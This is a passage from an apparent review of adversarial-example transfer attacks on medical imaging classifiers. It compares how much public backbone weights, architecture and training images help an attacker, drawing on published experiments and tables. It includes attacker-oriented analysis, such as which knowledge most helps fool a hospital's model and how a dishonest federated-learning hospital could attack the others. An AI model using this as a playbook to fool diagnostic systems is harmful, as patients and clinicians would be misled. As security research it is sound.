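| ImageNet | Medical images | 4%, 6%, 4% | 92.2% | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet photographs | 4%, 8%, 4% | About 80% | About 60% | About 50% |
| Random | Medical images | 8%, 16%, 8% | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| Random | ImageNet photographs | 8%, 16%, 8% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
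| Random | Random noise | 8%, 16%, 8% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

On skin images and X-rays, perturbations made from ImageNet photographs were much less effective against the randomly initialized networks, even at twice the size. On X-rays, perturbations made from medical images also became less effective, with their success falling from 81.7% to 45.9%. Part of the drop on X-rays may therefore have occurred because the randomly initialized network was harder to fool with any universal perturbation, whatever images it was made from.

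Dividing the fooling rate for ImageNet photographs by the rate for medical images roughly allows for this. On skin images, the ratio fell from 87% for the pretrained network to 54% for the randomly initialized one. On X-rays, it fell only from 61% to 48%. On retinal scans, it rose from about 80% to 101%, so ImageNet photographs did as well as medical images against a network with no ImageNet pretraining.

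Most of the evidence for this case comes from the skin result, but some of the difference on skin images could come from the quality of the networks rather than their starting weights. The randomly initialized skin network was a worse classifier, with an accuracy of 79.2% against 87.7% for the pretrained network. On the other tasks, the two kinds of network were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

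The fall from 81.7% to 45.9% on X-rays is also hard to interpret because pushing every X-ray into one class changes only about half the labels, while swapping the two classes can change nearly all of them. Hirano and colleagues found that the perturbation pushed most images into one class on VGG16 and VGG19, which did have ImageNet weights, so the rates were about 50%. The same may have happened with the randomly initialized Inception V3, in which case 45.9% is close to the most such a perturbation could achieve. The 22.2% for ImageNet photographs is well below that maximum.

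### Access to the target's weights

Minagi and colleagues computed every perturbation from the gradients of the network they were attacking, so the surrogate and the target were the same network. The study therefore shows that keeping training images secret does not protect a classifier whose weights are public, but it does not show that someone with only the original ImageNet weights could have made the same perturbations.

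They acknowledge this and give two reasons why it may not matter much. Developers often publish medical models, such as COVID-Net, which detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and hospitals may share models to avoid sharing patient data. That is a good reason to worry about white-box attacks, but it is not evidence about transfer. They also suggest that an attacker might estimate the weights of a private classifier, because it probably started from a well-known public network. They did not test this claim, which is the one in dispute. A direct test would compute the perturbation on the original ImageNet network, or on a surrogate fine-tuned from it, and try it on the medical classifier.

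In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) withheld the target's weights from the attacker, but they tested transfer in the opposite direction, from chest X-rays to everyday photographs. They trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations, to fool CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that detects pneumonia. They then used the generator to alter ImageNet photographs and tested whether the altered photographs fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

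With perturbations limited to 10 grey levels, a generator trained on chest X-rays changed VGG-19's labels for 40.8% of photographs, compared with 23.6% for random noise. The figures were 22.0% and 18.1% on ResNet-50, and 20.5% and 17.1% on DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 was therefore not an easier target, even though it has the same architecture as CheXNet. The success rates of about 99% in the abstract come from generators trained against ImageNet classifiers, not CheXNet.

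When Naseer and colleagues trained the generator on comics instead of X-rays, still against CheXNet, the rate on ResNet-50 rose to 33.7%. They note that X-rays have little texture, a feature that matters for fooling ImageNet networks. Transfer from a medical network to everyday photographs is therefore possible but weak at this perturbation limit, and it may differ from transfer in the other direction.

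### Attacks computed on the backbone alone

The best evidence that public weights suffice without the finished classifier comes from outside medicine. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) had already stated that such attacks require the fine-tuned model's feature extractor to stay close to the public one. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, sometimes adjusting all the weights and sometimes only the last layers. They then compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target models, each pair sharing the same backbone.

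They also tried an attack that needs no surrogate classifier. A backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layers base their decision on these. The attack changes the image so that its features become as different as possible from those of the original. It uses the loss

$$L_B(x,\tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(f_B(x),\, f_B(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one and $f_B$ the backbone. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The attack raises this loss by projected gradient descent, starting from a slightly randomized copy of the image, because at the original the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero.

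The attacker needs only the backbone and the image they want to alter, not training images, the correct label or a list of the target's classes. If the attack works, the target's last layers receive features unlike those they were trained to link with the right answer. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the target gives.

This attack worked better than almost all of the surrogates and came close to a white-box attack. For one backbone, a ResNet-50, Arakelyan and colleagues also compared it with an attacker who knew everything except the target's final weights. They trained two sets of classifiers with the same data and settings except for batch size (the number of images per training step), and used one set to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as these surrogates.

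Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about how the target was made. Their experiment shows only that an attacker with the backbone gained little from also knowing the training data and settings, because the near-perfect surrogates were built on the target's backbone too. None of the 20,000 pairs involved an attacker who knew the data and settings but had a different backbone. The two attacks also had different goals, one to change the features and the other to change the label, so some of the backbone attack's advantage may come from its method and not from what the attacker knew.

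None of the four datasets was medical. Two contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and the other two are more specialized, one containing cats and dogs and the other flowers. Surrogates transferred less well on the specialized datasets, and the same may be true of medical images. The backbones had also learned from unlabelled pictures, for example by restoring colour to grey ones, whereas most medical studies use standard ImageNet weights, which come from training on labels.

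The developer's fine-tuning method mattered more than anything else the attacker might not know. Surrogate attacks were nearly as effective as a white-box attack when the developer had trained only the last layers, but much less effective when the developer had trained all the weights. Extra knowledge about the target hardly helped in the second case. Hirano and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned every layer of their medical networks, so the weaker surrogate result is the relevant one for classifiers like theirs. The backbone attack remained effective with either fine-tuning method.

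The evidence that these attacks beat query-based ones is weak. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the query-based attack only 10 queries per image, although they report in their own review of such methods that the usual number is between 1,000 and 100,000.

### Newer attacks on public backbones

In later work, the backbone attack also lets the attacker control which wrong label the classifier gives. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pick a target picture and train a generator to give every altered image the same features as that picture. Any classifier built on the backbone should then give them all the same label. After the developer had fine-tuned all the weights, the attack still produced the chosen label for 84% to 100% of images, averaged over three sets of attacker's images. Defence designers now plan for attackers of this general kind, as in *Zero-Sacrifice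 Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026).

These tests used small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and the attacker's choice of images still affected the results. Lei and colleagues attacked classifiers of animal photographs whose backbone was unchanged. Their attack succeeded on 97.7% of images when the generator had been trained on the same collection, and on 60.8% when it had been trained on a different collection of small pictures. Medical images would probably differ more from the attacker's images than one collection of everyday pictures differs from another.

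*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer medical test. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a public network that outlines objects in pictures, and other researchers had adapted it to outline organs on CT scans. Xia and colleagues attacked the adapted model with perturbations computed only on public SAM, using no CT scans for training. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 grey levels and reduced the average Dice score, which measures how well the model's outlines overlap with the correct ones, from 81.88 to 5.22 out of 100.

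A standard iterative attack on SAM lowered the score only to 40.83. Fine-tuning alters the network's gradients in ways the attacker can't see, so Xia and colleagues changed the loss to add random noise to the gradients while computing the perturbation. This favours perturbations that still work when the gradients differ somewhat. The change accounted for most of the further drop, and on its own it brought the standard attack's score down to 6.34. Fine-tuning therefore gave the medical model some protection, but a better-designed attack removed most of it.

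This is strong evidence that public weights can be enough to attack a medical model, but the model outlined organs rather than making a diagnosis. Its developers had also adapted the backbone with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. A classifier with every layer fine-tuned may end up further from its public starting point. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that earlier attacks on SAM transferred to adapted models only to a limited degree. They attribute this to the mismatch between SAM's training pictures and the specialized images of the adapted models.

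The UNI2-h perturbation in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* also pushes features apart, but computing it required pathology images. The attack was strongest when the target used the same backbone, UNI2-h, with accuracy falling to 12.27%. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% with the Virchow2 backbone and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. On a separate collection of tumour slides, the same kind of perturbation lowered accuracy by only about 20%. Because the attacker had pathology images, the study can't show what an attacker could achieve with the public weights alone.

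A study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, comes closest to separating the value of public weights from that of medical data. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked private classifiers built on public EEG backbones. With no data for the task, an attack that only pushed a recording's features away from their starting point lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) by 5.9 percentage points on average. When the attacker also had 20 labelled recordings per class, a new attack lowered it by 22.9 points. The attacker can use these recordings to estimate where each class lies among the backbone's features, and then push a recording towards the wrong class.

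Attacks using public weights can exceed the 5.9 points, since Xia and colleagues greatly improved an attack of this type by changing its loss. But the new EEG attack was also much weaker when developers had fine-tuned the whole network, with an average drop of 14.0 points, compared with 31.8 when they had left the backbone unchanged. For seizure detection in new patients, the most clinical of the three tasks, the drop after full fine-tuning was between 5.6 and 10.3 points, and the classifiers were not much better than guessing even before the attack.

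The source of the attacker's recordings also mattered. In tests on imagined movements, 20 recordings per class from the target's own dataset lowered balanced accuracy by 20.1 points on average, and 100 per class lowered it by 30.3. When Cong and colleagues used 74 recordings per class from one person in a different dataset, the drop was 16.7 points, less than with 20 per class from the target's own dataset.

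## The case that architecture and training data matter as much

In the EEG experiments, attackers who had the public weights did much better once they also had recordings for the task. This fits a third view, that public weights are only one of several things that make two models alike, and architecture and training images matter as much. According to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), attacks transfer better when the attacker reduces the differences between the two models in both, but very few researchers have designed attacks that do this for medical images. Almost all the medical evidence on training data comes from the second half of the experiment by Bortsova and colleagues.

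### Splitting the images by patient

The group randomly divided the images for each task into two halves, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half. They trained the target networks on the first half and attacked them using surrogates trained on the same half, the second half, or roughly half of the second half. For the retinal task, these three sets held 39,030, 39,028 and 19,514 images. All the networks started from random weights, so shared ImageNet weights played no part.

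The table gives the target's AUC under attack, averaged over both attack methods and both target architectures, with retained AUC in brackets.

| Architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same half as the target | 0.44 (51%) | 0.48 (64%) | 0.41 (47%) |
| Same | Other half | 0.56 (65%) | 0.56 (75%) | 0.67 (77%) |
| Same | Half of the other half | 0.75 (88%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.65 (75%) |
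| Different | Same half as the target | 0.55 (64%) | 0.64 (86%) | 0.71 (82%) |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 (77%) | 0.65 (87%) | 0.74 (85%) |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 (93%) | 0.69 (91%) | 0.71 (81%) |

When the architectures matched, losing access to the target's images weakened the attack by 14 percentage points on retinal photographs, 11 on X-rays and 30 on pathology slides. Using a different architecture with the target's images weakened it by 13, 22 and 35 points. In their discussion, Bortsova and colleagues describe the effect of different images as a 30 to 40% increase in AUC on the retinal and pathology tasks, but according to their table the increases were 27% and 63%.

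When the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target, also changing its training images raised retained AUC only slightly on X-rays (86% to 87%) and pathology slides (82% to 85%). On those two tasks, an attacker who had guessed the wrong architecture would have gained very little by stealing the training images. The images still mattered on retinal photographs, where retained AUC rose from 64% to 77%. Attacks were weakest when both architecture and data differed, and the article's abstract describes a difference in architecture as amplifying the effect of different data. On X-rays and pathology slides, however, different data had less effect when the architectures differed than when they matched.

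Comparing the smallest set with the full other half shows how much the number of images matters, since neither contains any of the target's images. On retinal photographs, halving the surrogate's training set raised retained AUC from 65% to 88%. This 23-point rise weakened the attack more than the 14-point rise from not having the target's own images. On X-rays, halving the set raised retained AUC by only 4 points, and on pathology slides it made the attack slightly stronger.

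### Differences between the two surrogate architectures

The retinal averages combine two very different results. The table, from the supplement, lists in order the retained AUC for surrogates trained on the same half of the data as the target, on the other half, and on a quarter drawn from that other half.

| Target and surrogate | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 attacked from Inception-v3 | 32% / 62% / 81% | 57% / 83% / 87% |
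| DenseNet-121 attacked from Inception-v3 | 59% / 78% / 86% | 69% / 92% / 91% |
| Inception-v3 attacked from DenseNet-121 | 59% / 65% / 96% | 69% / 70% / 97% |
| DenseNet-121 attacked from DenseNet-121 | 53% / 53% / 90% | 62% / 60% / 90% |

Inception-v3 surrogates lost 19 to 30 points when trained on other patients' images. DenseNet-121 surrogates lost at most 6 points, and none against another DenseNet-121. According to the article's text, different data protected both target architectures against both attacks, but here it did not protect a DenseNet-121 target from a DenseNet-121 surrogate. Against that target, an attacker with a DenseNet-121 and enough retinal photographs from other patients would have done as well as one with the target's own training images.

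Halving the data instead hurt the DenseNet-121 surrogates more, making them almost useless, while the Inception-v3 surrogates, already weakened, lost less. Bortsova and colleagues trained only one surrogate of each architecture on each set, so all four DenseNet-121 figures for the smallest set come from a single network, and one bad training run could account for them. The network may also have had too few images to learn the task from random weights, as DenseNet-121 reached a clean AUC of only 0.58 when trained on 3,906 retinal photographs. The surrogates' own clean AUC would help to settle this, but the published tables don't give it.

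On X-rays, both architectures followed the average more closely. Changing which half of the training data was used reduced the attacker's success by 8 to 17 points when the architectures matched and by at most 3 when they differed.

The pathology effect was largest between DenseNet-121 networks, where retained AUC rose from 42% to 78% under the single-step attack and from 38% to 79% under the iterative one. For Inception-v3 surrogates, the supplement lists identical AUCs whether they were trained on all of the other half of the data or on only half of it, in all four combinations of target and attack. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to match this closely, so the group may have tested one surrogate twice or copied the figures. The evidence that halving the surrogate's data does not weaken transfer on pathology slides therefore comes only from the DenseNet-121 surrogates, whose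 attacks transferred slightly better after training on fewer images.

### Targets trained on a small archive

A hospital with a small private archive may face an attacker who has far more images from elsewhere. The group simulated this case by training the targets on a tenth of the first half of each dataset (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 pathology patches) and the surrogates on all of the other half.

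| Architecture | Start of both models | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| No attack | Random | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.13 (15%) | 0.58 (84%) | 0.73 (93%) |
| Same | Random | 0.60 (99%) | 0.63 (99%) | 0.78 (96%) |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.45 (51%) | 0.62 (90%) | 0.75 (96%) |
| Different | Random | 0.60 (100%) | 0.63 (99%) | 0.79 (98%) |

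The attacks barely affected the randomly initialized targets, but on two of the three tasks those targets were also poor classifiers. The retinal model kept 99% of its clean AUC, which is not very reassuring because that AUC was 0.61, too low for any hospital to use. The pathology result is more meaningful because those targets had a respectable clean AUC of 0.81. They kept 96% of it when attacked from the same architecture, whereas targets trained on ten times as many images had kept 77% against surrogates trained on the same other half of the data. A target trained on few images may be harder to attack, perhaps because it learns features that a surrogate with more data does not share.

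Among pretrained networks, the result depended heavily on the type of image. On retinal photographs, the attack was nearly as strong as when both models had trained on the same images, and the target kept 15% of its AUC instead of 0%. For one pair of DenseNet-121 networks, projected gradient descent lowered the AUC to 0.01 even though the surrogate had trained on none of the target's images. Shared ImageNet weights largely made up for the missing data on retinal photographs. But on X-rays the target kept 84% of its AUC, up from 40% in the full-size experiment, and on pathology slides it kept 93%, up from 70%.

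The experiment changed the images and shrank the training set at the same time, so either change could have caused these rises. Separating the two effects would require using a pretrained surrogate trained on the whole second half to attack a pretrained target trained on the whole first half. Bortsova and colleagues do not report that combination, but they trained both kinds of network and published all their models, so the test would need no further training.

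### Images from another hospital

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on private images are less exposed than those built on public ones, if the attacker is an outsider and the models are otherwise equal. Their experiment supports this for an outsider whose images come from the same source as the target's. But an outsider usually has images from a public collection or another hospital's archive, where the cameras, patients and labelling may all differ from the target's.

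Differences in labelling alone could have a large effect on transfer. As Ghamizi and colleagues describe, the labels of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert come from two different automatic programs, and CheXpert has a separate value for uncertain findings. PadChest, a third public collection, takes its labels from radiology reports, 27% of which trained physicians annotated by hand. A surrogate and a target trained on different collections may therefore learn different boundaries between sick and healthy. The split into halves probably understates what an attacker loses by using another hospital's images.

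The loss may also be smaller when hospitals standardize how they prepare images. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, argue that standardizing makes the hospitals' data more alike, which helps attacks transfer. They did not test this by varying the preparation.

No published experiment appears to settle how much the surrogate's training data matters. Researchers would have to train a target on CheXpert, for example, and attack it from surrogates trained on CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR (another public chest X-ray collection), with everything else fixed. No one appears to have done this with ISIC and other collections of skin images either.

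Outside medicine, Alecci, Conti and colleagues varied the image source under controlled conditions in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023). For each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected 10,000 images through Bing and 10,000 through Google. They fine-tuned AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 networks on each set, then used each network as a surrogate to attack every other. Seven attack methods based on the surrogate or its outputs worked better when the architectures matched, even if the images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, these attacks almost always failed.

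Alecci and colleagues also report that images from a different source were usable but noticeably less effective than the target's own. Their design may understate the loss that would occur between hospitals. They removed duplicate pictures within each set but describe no check for pictures that both search engines returned. Their perturbations were also far larger than the medical ones, with limits of up to 0.3 of the intensity range, or about 77 grey levels.

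The failure of adversarial examples to transfer across architectures does not always hold in medical imaging. On retinal photographs, pretrained networks of different architectures kept only 25% of their AUC under transferred attacks.

The same experiment varied a third feature of the training data, the proportion of images in each class. A mismatch in this proportion between surrogate and target could greatly weaken an attack. On the task of telling men from women, when the target had trained on four images of one class for each image of the other, the best method always succeeded in getting images of the rarer class misclassified as the more common one, but the reverse was very hard. If this holds for medical classifiers, hiding a rare disease would be easier than faking one. Developers can change the balance, though. For the retinal task, Bortsova and colleagues balanced the classes in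 each training batch.

The design would suit chest X-rays. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reduces it to four cases, pairing the same or a different dataset with the same or a different architecture. Running these cases on X-rays from two hospitals, once with ImageNet weights and once with random weights, would measure how well an attacker can use outside images in place of the target's own. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) gives another reason to vary the data, because an attacker who knows nothing about the target should not know its training set or classes.

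### Chest X-ray networks from different collections

Ghamizi and colleagues attacked each of six X-ray networks with adversarial examples made on the other networks and with examples made using its own weights. Five of the networks had each trained on a single collection, and the sixth, called AllD, had trained on three collections combined. The researchers used 5,120 images from ChestX-ray14 and projected gradient descent with 25 steps and a budget of 1 grey level.

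They measured success with a version of accuracy suited to X-rays that show several diseases at once:

$$acc_k = \frac{|T_k(y) \cap T_k(\hat{y})|}{k}$$

Here $y$ is the list of correct labels, each 0 or 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's list of scores for the same 18 diseases. $T_k$ selects the $k$ diseases with the highest values. The measure is the share of the network's top $k$ diseases that are also in the correct top $k$, so a higher value under attack means the attack did less harm. Ghamizi and colleagues used $k=1$ and $k=3$. The table compares an attack computed on the target's own weights with the range of results from the other five networks.

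| Target's training images | Own weights, k=1 | Other networks, k=1 | Own weights, k=3 | Other networks, k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% | 21.6–21.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% | 6.1–6.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% | 34.9–35.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% | 27.0–27.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% | 26.1–27.6% |
| AllD | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% | 36.1–36.8% |

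For a given target, the choice among the other five networks changed top-1 accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. This may not mean that an attacker can train on any hospital's X-rays, because top-1 accuracy probably reflects something other than the strength of the attack. For three of the six targets, an attack on the target's own weights left accuracy higher than any transferred attack did, even though an attacker who has those weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

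Low accuracy before the attack is one likely explanation. Ghamizi and colleagues give no clean values of $acc_k$, and a network that already ranked the diseases badly would look equally vulnerable to every surrogate. Picking diseases at random would score 5.6% for $k=1$ and 16.7% for $k=3$, close to several figures in the table. The measure also handles ties badly. If an X-ray shows one disease, the other 17 labels are all 0, so two of the "correct" top three are arbitrary.

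The results for larger budgets raise the same doubt. As the budget grew, top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, but top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack should not do worse with it. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

Ghamizi and colleagues mainly find that conclusions about robustness change with the dataset and the measure. By top-1 accuracy, the ChestX-ray14 network was about ten times as robust as the CheXpert one, but by top-3 accuracy the combined network was the most robust. They conclude that mixing collections makes a model less robust, but only the top-1 figures support this. When they used a different attack that pushed predictions towards diseases that rarely occur together, the RSNA network had the smallest errors by two measures, but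 its top-1 and top-3 accuracy were both zero.

Accuracy under attack also varied with the test images. When the attack used the ChestX-ray14 network's own weights, the network's top-1 accuracy was 13.8% on ChestX-ray14 images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. Without clean baselines, these differences could mostly reflect how well the network classifies images from each collection, rather than the effect of the attack. They are still a good reason not to generalize from one X-ray collection.

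### Networks that never learned the diagnoses

Curl and colleagues report that adversarial examples transferred between convolutional networks at a rate of 52.8% on CheXpert X-rays and 95.4% on DermaMNIST, a skin-image benchmark made from HAM10000. None of the networks had been fine-tuned on medical images, so the difference does not establish that skin classifiers are far easier to attack than X-ray classifiers.

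DermaMNIST has seven classes, and a network choosing among them evenly at random would be wrong about 86% of the time, so most of the 95.4% could be errors the network would make without an attack. Curl and colleagues say the CheXpert rate is low because one X-ray can have several labels, which might make transfer harder. Yet the rate for vision transformers, a different family of networks, was 100% on the same X-rays, whether or not the attacker had the target's weights. Errors made before any attack could explain both figures more simply.

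Six of the seven attack methods, from the single-step method to elaborate iterative ones, also had suspiciously similar average transfer rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seventh reached 92.3% by combining gradients from all the networks in the same family, but that family includes the target, so the attacker was using the target's own weights and the result is not transfer.

Because the networks had learned from no skin collection, the study can't show whether ISIC images could replace a hospital's own skin photographs.

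### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without exchanging patients' images. A server sends the current weights to each hospital, which trains them further on its own images and returns them, and the server averages the results. Darzi and colleagues studied a dishonest hospital that follows this procedure but later computes adversarial examples to fool the others.

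Researchers simulated three hospitals by dividing public collections of brain scans and lymph node patches into separate parts. The sets were small, with about 1,430 images for each of two brain tumour tasks and 2,150 for pathology. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images per task. Of the adversarial examples that fooled the attacker's own model, 75% to 91% also fooled the other hospitals' models.

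*The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower rate of about 40% to 60% for the other hospitals when every altered image is counted. The higher rate assumes that the attacker first tries each image on their own model and submits only those that fool it, as a fraudster who can choose among many patients would do.

The follow-up also tested whether the attacker could use the weights from earlier rounds of training. The dishonest hospital built up a perturbation over the last ten rounds and used it as the starting point for a single further step. This changed 90.9% of labels on pathology patches, averaged over all three hospitals, compared with 61.0% for 20 ordinary steps and 82.3% for 40. Some of the gain may come from the step size. The budget allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05, but each ordinary step changed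 it by only 0.001, so 20 steps could move it at most 0.02 from its random starting point. The stored perturbation could already use the whole budget.

All three hospitals used the same architecture and received the same weights at the start of every round. Their models diverged only during each hospital's brief training, so the attacker's model was very close to the target. The hospitals had different images, but these came from the same public collection for each task and so differed less than images from real hospitals would. The high rates are therefore weak evidence that training data matter little. Darzi and colleagues warn that findings from ordinary training may not apply to federated learning, and their own findings likewise may not apply to two hospitals that train their models separately.

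## Which piece of knowledge helps an attacker most

An attacker with limited time may have to choose between finding out how the target's weights were initialized, which architecture it has and which images its developers used. The results of Bortsova and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much each helps. When two attacks differ in only one of these pieces of knowledge, its value is the target's retained AUC under the less-informed attack minus its retained AUC under the better-informed one, in percentage points.

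When the target is a pretrained retinal network, knowing about the pretraining helps an attacker more than knowing the architecture. Adversarial examples made on a pretrained surrogate with the target's architecture leave the target with 0% of its AUC. The target keeps 85% if the surrogate has the same architecture but is randomly initialized, and 25% if the surrogate is pretrained but has a different architecture.

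### The medical results on one scale

The table shows the same subtraction for each factor. Each average covers four comparisons (two target architectures, each under two attacks). The brackets give the lowest and highest of the four, calculated from the supplement.

| What the attacker gets right | Other conditions | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained surrogate for a pretrained target | Same architecture, same images | 85 (72 to 96) | 31 (20 to 44) | 12 (−1 to 24) |
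| Pretrained surrogate for a pretrained target | Different architecture, same images | 67 (57 to 75) | 11 (2 to 19) | 0 (−4 to 2) |
| Random surrogate for a random target | Same architecture, same images | 23 (−1 to 35) | 19 (16 to 23) | 22 (4 to 44) |
| Architecture | Both pretrained, same images | 25 (17 to 33) | 25 (20 to 34) | 16 (9 to 24) |
| Architecture | Both random, same images | 13 (6 to 27) | 22 (17 to 26) | 35 (30 to 42) |
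| Training images | Both random, same architecture | 14 (−2 to 30) | 11 (8 to 17) | 30 (18 to 41) |

Against pretrained retinal targets, pretraining the surrogate helped far more than matching the architecture, with every network and attack tested. On X-rays, pretraining added 31 points overall and matching the architecture added 25, but this difference came entirely from DenseNet-121. The two helped about equally against Inception-v3. On pathology slides, matching the architecture helped slightly more on average, because pretraining the surrogate gained nothing against Inception-v3.

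The order is different again for randomly initialized targets. Matching the initialization helped most on retinal photographs, while matching the architecture helped most on X-rays and pathology slides. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that architecture mattered more than training images on X-rays and pathology slides, and about equally on retinal photographs. The evidence is strongest for X-rays, where architecture mattered more in all four comparisons. On pathology slides, architecture mattered more for Inception-v3, but the two factors were about equal for DenseNet-121.

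Some of these values could not have been higher. When pretrained retinal networks had different architectures, the target already retained only 25% of its AUC, so matching the architecture could remove at most another 25 points, which it did. Matching the architecture also removed 25 points for X-rays, but the target still retained 40% of its AUC, so a stronger effect would have been visible there.

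### Knowledge that pays off only in combination

How much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker already knows. A pretrained X-ray target kept 76% of its AUC when the surrogate shared neither its architecture nor its pretraining. An attacker who learned about the pretraining first would lower that figure by 11 points, and then by another 25 after learning the architecture. If the attacker learned the architecture first, the figure would fall by 5 points, and then by another 31 with the pretraining.

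One way to divide such a joint gain is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors can be added, which gives its Shapley value. On X-rays, this value is 21 points for pretraining and 15 for architecture. The corresponding values are 76 and 16 on retinal photographs, and 6 and 10 on pathology slides.

Architecture and training images interact even more strongly on pathology slides. Between randomly initialized networks, the right architecture alone added 8 points and the right images alone added 3, but both together added 38, so an attacker with only one of the two would have gained little. On retinal photographs the gains were nearly additive: 12 points from the architecture alone, 13 from the images alone and 26 from both.

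### Exposed targets and matching surrogates

Pretraining may make a target easier to attack, and the attacker may also gain by pretraining the surrogate. Comparing pairs of pretrained networks with pairs of randomly initialized ones can't separate these two effects, because the target and the surrogate change at once.

Separating the effects of pretraining the target and pretraining the surrogate changes the interpretation of the pathology reversal. When both models had the same architecture and random initialization, the target retained 47% of its AUC under attack. Pretraining only the target raised this to 82%, and pretraining the surrogate as well lowered it to 70%. A matching surrogate therefore helped the attacker on pathology slides too, but not enough to offset the effect of pretraining the target. On retinal photographs, pretraining the target raised retained AUC by 34 points, and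 pretraining the surrogate as well then lowered it by 85. On X-rays, the corresponding changes were 7 and 31 points.

A pretrained target's exposure therefore depends on which surrogate attackers normally use. Pretrained targets would be safer than randomly initialized ones on all three tasks if attackers always had the right architecture and started from random weights. If attackers always used ImageNet weights, pretrained targets would be much more exposed on retinal photographs (0% retained, compared with 74% for randomly initialized targets) and X-rays (40% compared with 83%), and about equally exposed on pathology slides (70% compared with 69%). Attackers are probably more likely to use ImageNet weights because they are so common.

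### The missing combinations

The target and the surrogate can each be pretrained or randomly initialized. They may or may not share an architecture, and may or may not share training images. That makes 16 combinations for each task. Bortsova and colleagues report results for ten of these with full-size training sets. The other six all involve different training images and at least one pretrained network.

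The most important missing test is an attack on a pretrained target using a pretrained surrogate fine-tuned on images from other patients. This is probably the most likely attack on a hospital with a large private archive. Without that test, we don't know how much having the training images helps an attacker against a pretrained target, because the figures of 14, 11 and 30 points come only from randomly initialized networks.

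The experiment with small training sets gives a rough upper limit on how much matching the images helps an attacker. Pretrained pairs of the same architecture, trained on small sets of different images, had a higher retained AUC than pairs trained on full-size sets of shared images. The difference was 15 points on retinal photographs, 44 on X-rays and 23 on pathology slides. These differences include any effect of the smaller training set, so they are upper limits only if a smaller set never makes a pretrained target easier to attack.

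On retinal photographs, knowing the images probably helps an attacker much less than knowing the pretraining, which is worth 85 points. On X-rays, knowing the images could help more than knowing the pretraining (31 points) and the architecture (25 points), or it could help hardly at all. The ranking on pathology slides is just as uncertain.

### Luck in training

The medical tables have no error bars, so random variation in training could also change the ranking. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, studied this variation with 102 VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images. The networks differed only in their initial random weights, and two served as surrogates for the other 100, which were the targets.

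Katzir and Elovici made 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate, with identical settings for each matching pair, and checked how often both examples in a pair had the same outcome on a target. The outcomes matched in 80% of cases for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. But in most of these matches, both examples had failed. Excluding the examples that fooled no target lowered agreement to 27% and 14%.

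They conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular image will work, even with the target's architecture and training data, and that transfer is poorly suited to anyone who cannot risk failure. They give the example of a traveller trying to fool an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. A fraudster who needs one specific patient's image to work has the same problem. A fraudster who alters hundreds of images and loses little when some fail cares more about the average success rate.

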